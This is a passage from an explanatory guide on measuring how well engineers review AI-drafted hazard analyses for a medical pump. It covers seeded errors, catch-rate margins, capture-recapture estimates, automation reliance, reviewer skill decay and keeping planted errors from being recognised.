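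Suppose that two engineers have reviewed drafts containing 60 seeded errors in total, without seeing each other's findings:

| Errors caught | Wrong claims (30) | Missing items (30) | All (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 26 | 16 | 42 |
| Second engineer | 25 | 14 | 39 |
| Both engineers | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| At least one engineer | 28 | 20 | 48 |

The team caught 80% of the errors overall, but it caught 93% of the wrong claims and only 67% of the missing items. The second engineer caught 65% of all errors but only 6 of the 18 that the first missed, which is close to what the nuclear formulas give for high dependence. The company now has an estimate of dependence from its own reviews, although 18 errors are too few for a precise one.

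The 80% is uncertain too. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share caught and n is the number of seeded errors. With 60 seeded errors, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 90%. For the 30 missing items alone, the range is about 50% to 84%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded errors. If the company repeated the test with 60 new errors and the rate fell to 70%, the drop could easily be due to chance.

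Even these ranges are too narrow if a few drafts contain all the errors, because one rushed review could miss many of them at once. With three errors in each draft, the company needs 20 drafts to reach 60 errors. A small company would have to combine results from several products or add tests on old pumps.

Sorting the misses by type is also worthwhile. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports a study with 95 known cancers. Six of the 15 invasive lobular cancers were missed by at least one first reader, compared with only 7 of the 70 cancers of the most common type. If the pump engineers often miss keypad faults, the company will learn more from that pattern than from their overall score.

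### Comparing results with and without the AI

A catch rate of 67% for missing items doesn't show whether the draft helped or hurt. To find out, the company could randomly assign some engineers to work with the draft and others to work from only the design documents and test logs, with the same number of hours. If the engineers without the draft list 80% of the hazards deleted from it, the draft is probably narrowing the others' search. The company should also compare the finished analyses as a whole, because the draft may list other hazards that engineers without it miss.

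For an AI that checks rows, Gan and Gan suggest a more detailed comparison based on a standard measure of how well someone tells wrong rows from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An engineer who rejects 80% of the wrong rows scores 2.1 if they also reject 10% of the right ones, and 1.1 if they reject 40% of the right ones.

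In Gan and Gan's model, a team's squared score is the sum of its members' squared scores when they fully combine independent evidence. Suppose engineers alone catch 60% of the wrong rows, an AI reviewer alone catches 70%, and each rejects 10% of the right ones. Their squared scores are 2.4 and 3.3, so together they should reach about 5.6, which means catching 86% of the wrong rows while still rejecting 10% of the right ones. If engineers who see the AI's findings catch only 75%, they may be dismissing correct findings, accepting the AI's mistakes or missing the same errors as the AI. Part of the shortfall may also come from the AI giving a plain pass or fail instead of a graded score.

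### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Seeded errors show how well reviewers find known problems. Comparing two separate lists of hazards can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones everyone missed. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

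Suppose one engineer finds 20 hazards and another finds 18, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 26. The second engineer found 12 of the first's 20, or 60%. If that engineer finds 60% of all hazards, then 18 is 60% of the total, which must be 30:

20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

By this estimate, four hazards are on neither list. The estimate is very uncertain because the lists are so short, and the true number could plausibly be from zero to about nine.

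Software researchers have used the method to decide whether a document needs another inspection. If the pump company wanted to find at least 90% of hazards, it would order another review, because 26 out of 30 is 87%. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated code inspections by two people and found that a version of the formula adjusted for small samples led to better decisions than never inspecting again. For the pump, the adjusted version also gives about 30 hazards.

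The method assumes that a hazard's being on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if both engineers start from the same AI draft. Suppose 10 of the 12 shared hazards are on both lists only because the draft contained them. Apart from those, one engineer found 10 and the other 8, with 2 in common. The estimate for hazards outside the draft is then 10 × 8 / 2 = 40, which makes 50 in total. The engineers found 26 of these, so about 24 are missing instead of 4. This estimate is very rough because it depends on only two shared hazards, and the small-sample version gives 16 missing. Either way, the draft made the analysis look much more complete than it was.

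The engineers should therefore make the lists for this calculation before they open the draft. Removing the draft's entries afterwards works less well, because reading the draft may already have led both engineers towards the same ideas.

Separate lists can still give too low an estimate, because some hazards are hard for everybody to find. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, two engineers together caught 85%. Capture-recapture would suggest that only about 4% remained, when the true figure was 15%. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* warns that this method gives no direct way to test whether the lists are independent, as it assumes. A review of French medical databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three sources. The pump company could use bench tests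 or hospital reports as the third. With only two lists, it should treat the estimate as a minimum, so a low number is a poor reason to stop looking.

### Choosing a remedy

Different results call for different changes to the review:

| Result | Possible cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers catch few missing items | The draft narrows their search, or none of them has seen such faults | Have them list hazards before opening the draft, and give one of them reports of past failures |
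| Engineers accept many wrong claims | They judge whether a row sounds right without opening the evidence | Have them record the document or test that supports each row |
| Second reviewers spend less and less time and add little | They rely on the first reviewer | Hide the first reviewer's comments and tell each person their own results |
| Engineers often dismiss correct AI findings | The AI raises too many false alarms, or gives no evidence they can check | Reduce the false alarms, have the AI cite its evidence and require a reason for each dismissal |

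Adding a third engineer would not directly address any of these causes. More training in reading test logs would not help much with missing items either, because the engineer can't tell from the draft which log to open.

The company should look at review time and catch rate together. If the second engineer spends less time but the catch rate doesn't fall, as seemed to happen with Cymek's second inspectors who saw a colleague's marks, the engineer may be working efficiently. If the catch rate falls while time stays the same, as happened with the students who checked circuit boards after a robot, asking for more hours is unlikely to help.

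Engineers may be right to dismiss a high proportion of AI findings, since most of the findings may be wrong, as they were in the London mammography study. To measure how often they wrongly dismiss one, the company could delete a real hazard from the draft, add it to the AI reviewer's findings and see whether the engineers accept it.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A team that does well this year may do worse after several years of starting from AI drafts. Gan and Gan describe a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study could not rule out changes in their effort or their patients. The *International AI Safety Report* probably cites the same study.

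A better AI could make the loss worse. Gan and Gan model an organisation that pays for its staff to practise finding errors without an automated checker. The better the checker, the less their skill adds while it is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. Their simulation shows what happens when the checker then stops working:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
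|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the model bears the full consequences of its errors and knows that skills fade, so it is not careless. Over a long period that includes failures, the best checker still leads to fewer missed errors than the worst (8.8% against 15.0%). The danger lies mostly in the first periods after the best checker fails, before staff have rebuilt their skill.

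These figures come from assumptions, not measurements, and the pump company's AI writes drafts as well as checking them. But its engineers could lose practice in the same way if they never analyse a pump from scratch. The AI might also fail without warning on a pump design unlike those it has seen before. Gan and Gan recommend testing the AI itself on new cases from current work, since a falling score can reveal such a failure.

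Retraining after a failure may come too late. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to do the job safely, they lose 10% of their skill each quarter, and new training takes four quarters to help. A team that starts at 1 falls to 0.73 by the fourth quarter. To stay at 1 or above, it has to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37.

Some industries require regular practice for this reason. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass a test every year. Encouraging practice without recording it is less reliable. US regulators urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but a 2016 government audit found that the regulators lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

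The pump company could have each engineer analyse one older pump a year without AI and score the analysis against the pump's known faults. This would give engineers practice and measure their unaided skill. A single test will not show a small decline. Gan and Gan calculate that, in their example, even 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones are too few to detect the loss from one period to the next. The company should therefore combine engineers' results and look for changes over several years.

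### When staff learn to recognise the planted errors

Scores can also rise because people learn what planted errors look like. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of the fake threats over the four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognize images they had seen before, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The data could not separate the two explanations.

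Some fake threats are also easy to spot because they look wrong. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to judge how realistic 600 images were. By the screeners' ratings, about a third were unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through another object, or a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener could learn to look for these flaws instead of for weapons.

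A change in writing style or an edit date could reveal a seeded error in a hazard analysis. To prevent this, the company could have the AI tool rewrite the altered row and its neighbours in the same style, and could remove the editing history from the copy. Before using a set of errors, the company could ask an engineer outside the review to guess which rows were changed. If the guesses are much better than chance, the errors need to be hidden better. Deleting a hazard leaves no odd wording, but gaps in the row numbers or references to the missing row can still reveal the deletion.

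Engineers talk to each other, so the company should also retire each error after a few uses and compare the catch rates for new and reused errors. If engineers catch 90% of the reused errors and 65% of the new ones, they probably recognize many of the reused ones, and the rate for new errors is the better estimate of how often they catch errors.

It is better to reveal where the seeded errors were, or that there were none, only after the review is over. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as fake images may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. An engineer who learns that a draft has no seeded errors, or none left to find, may relax in the same way. Delaying the feedback may do little harm, because Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

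Airports test screeners with fake images and also by sending people through with real prohibited items. The pump company can't plant a dangerous fault in a pump on sale, but whenever a bench test or hospital report reveals a new hazard, it can go back to the review and check whether the engineers missed it. If they catch 80% of the seeded errors but keep missing hazards like these, the seeded errors are too easy to spot.
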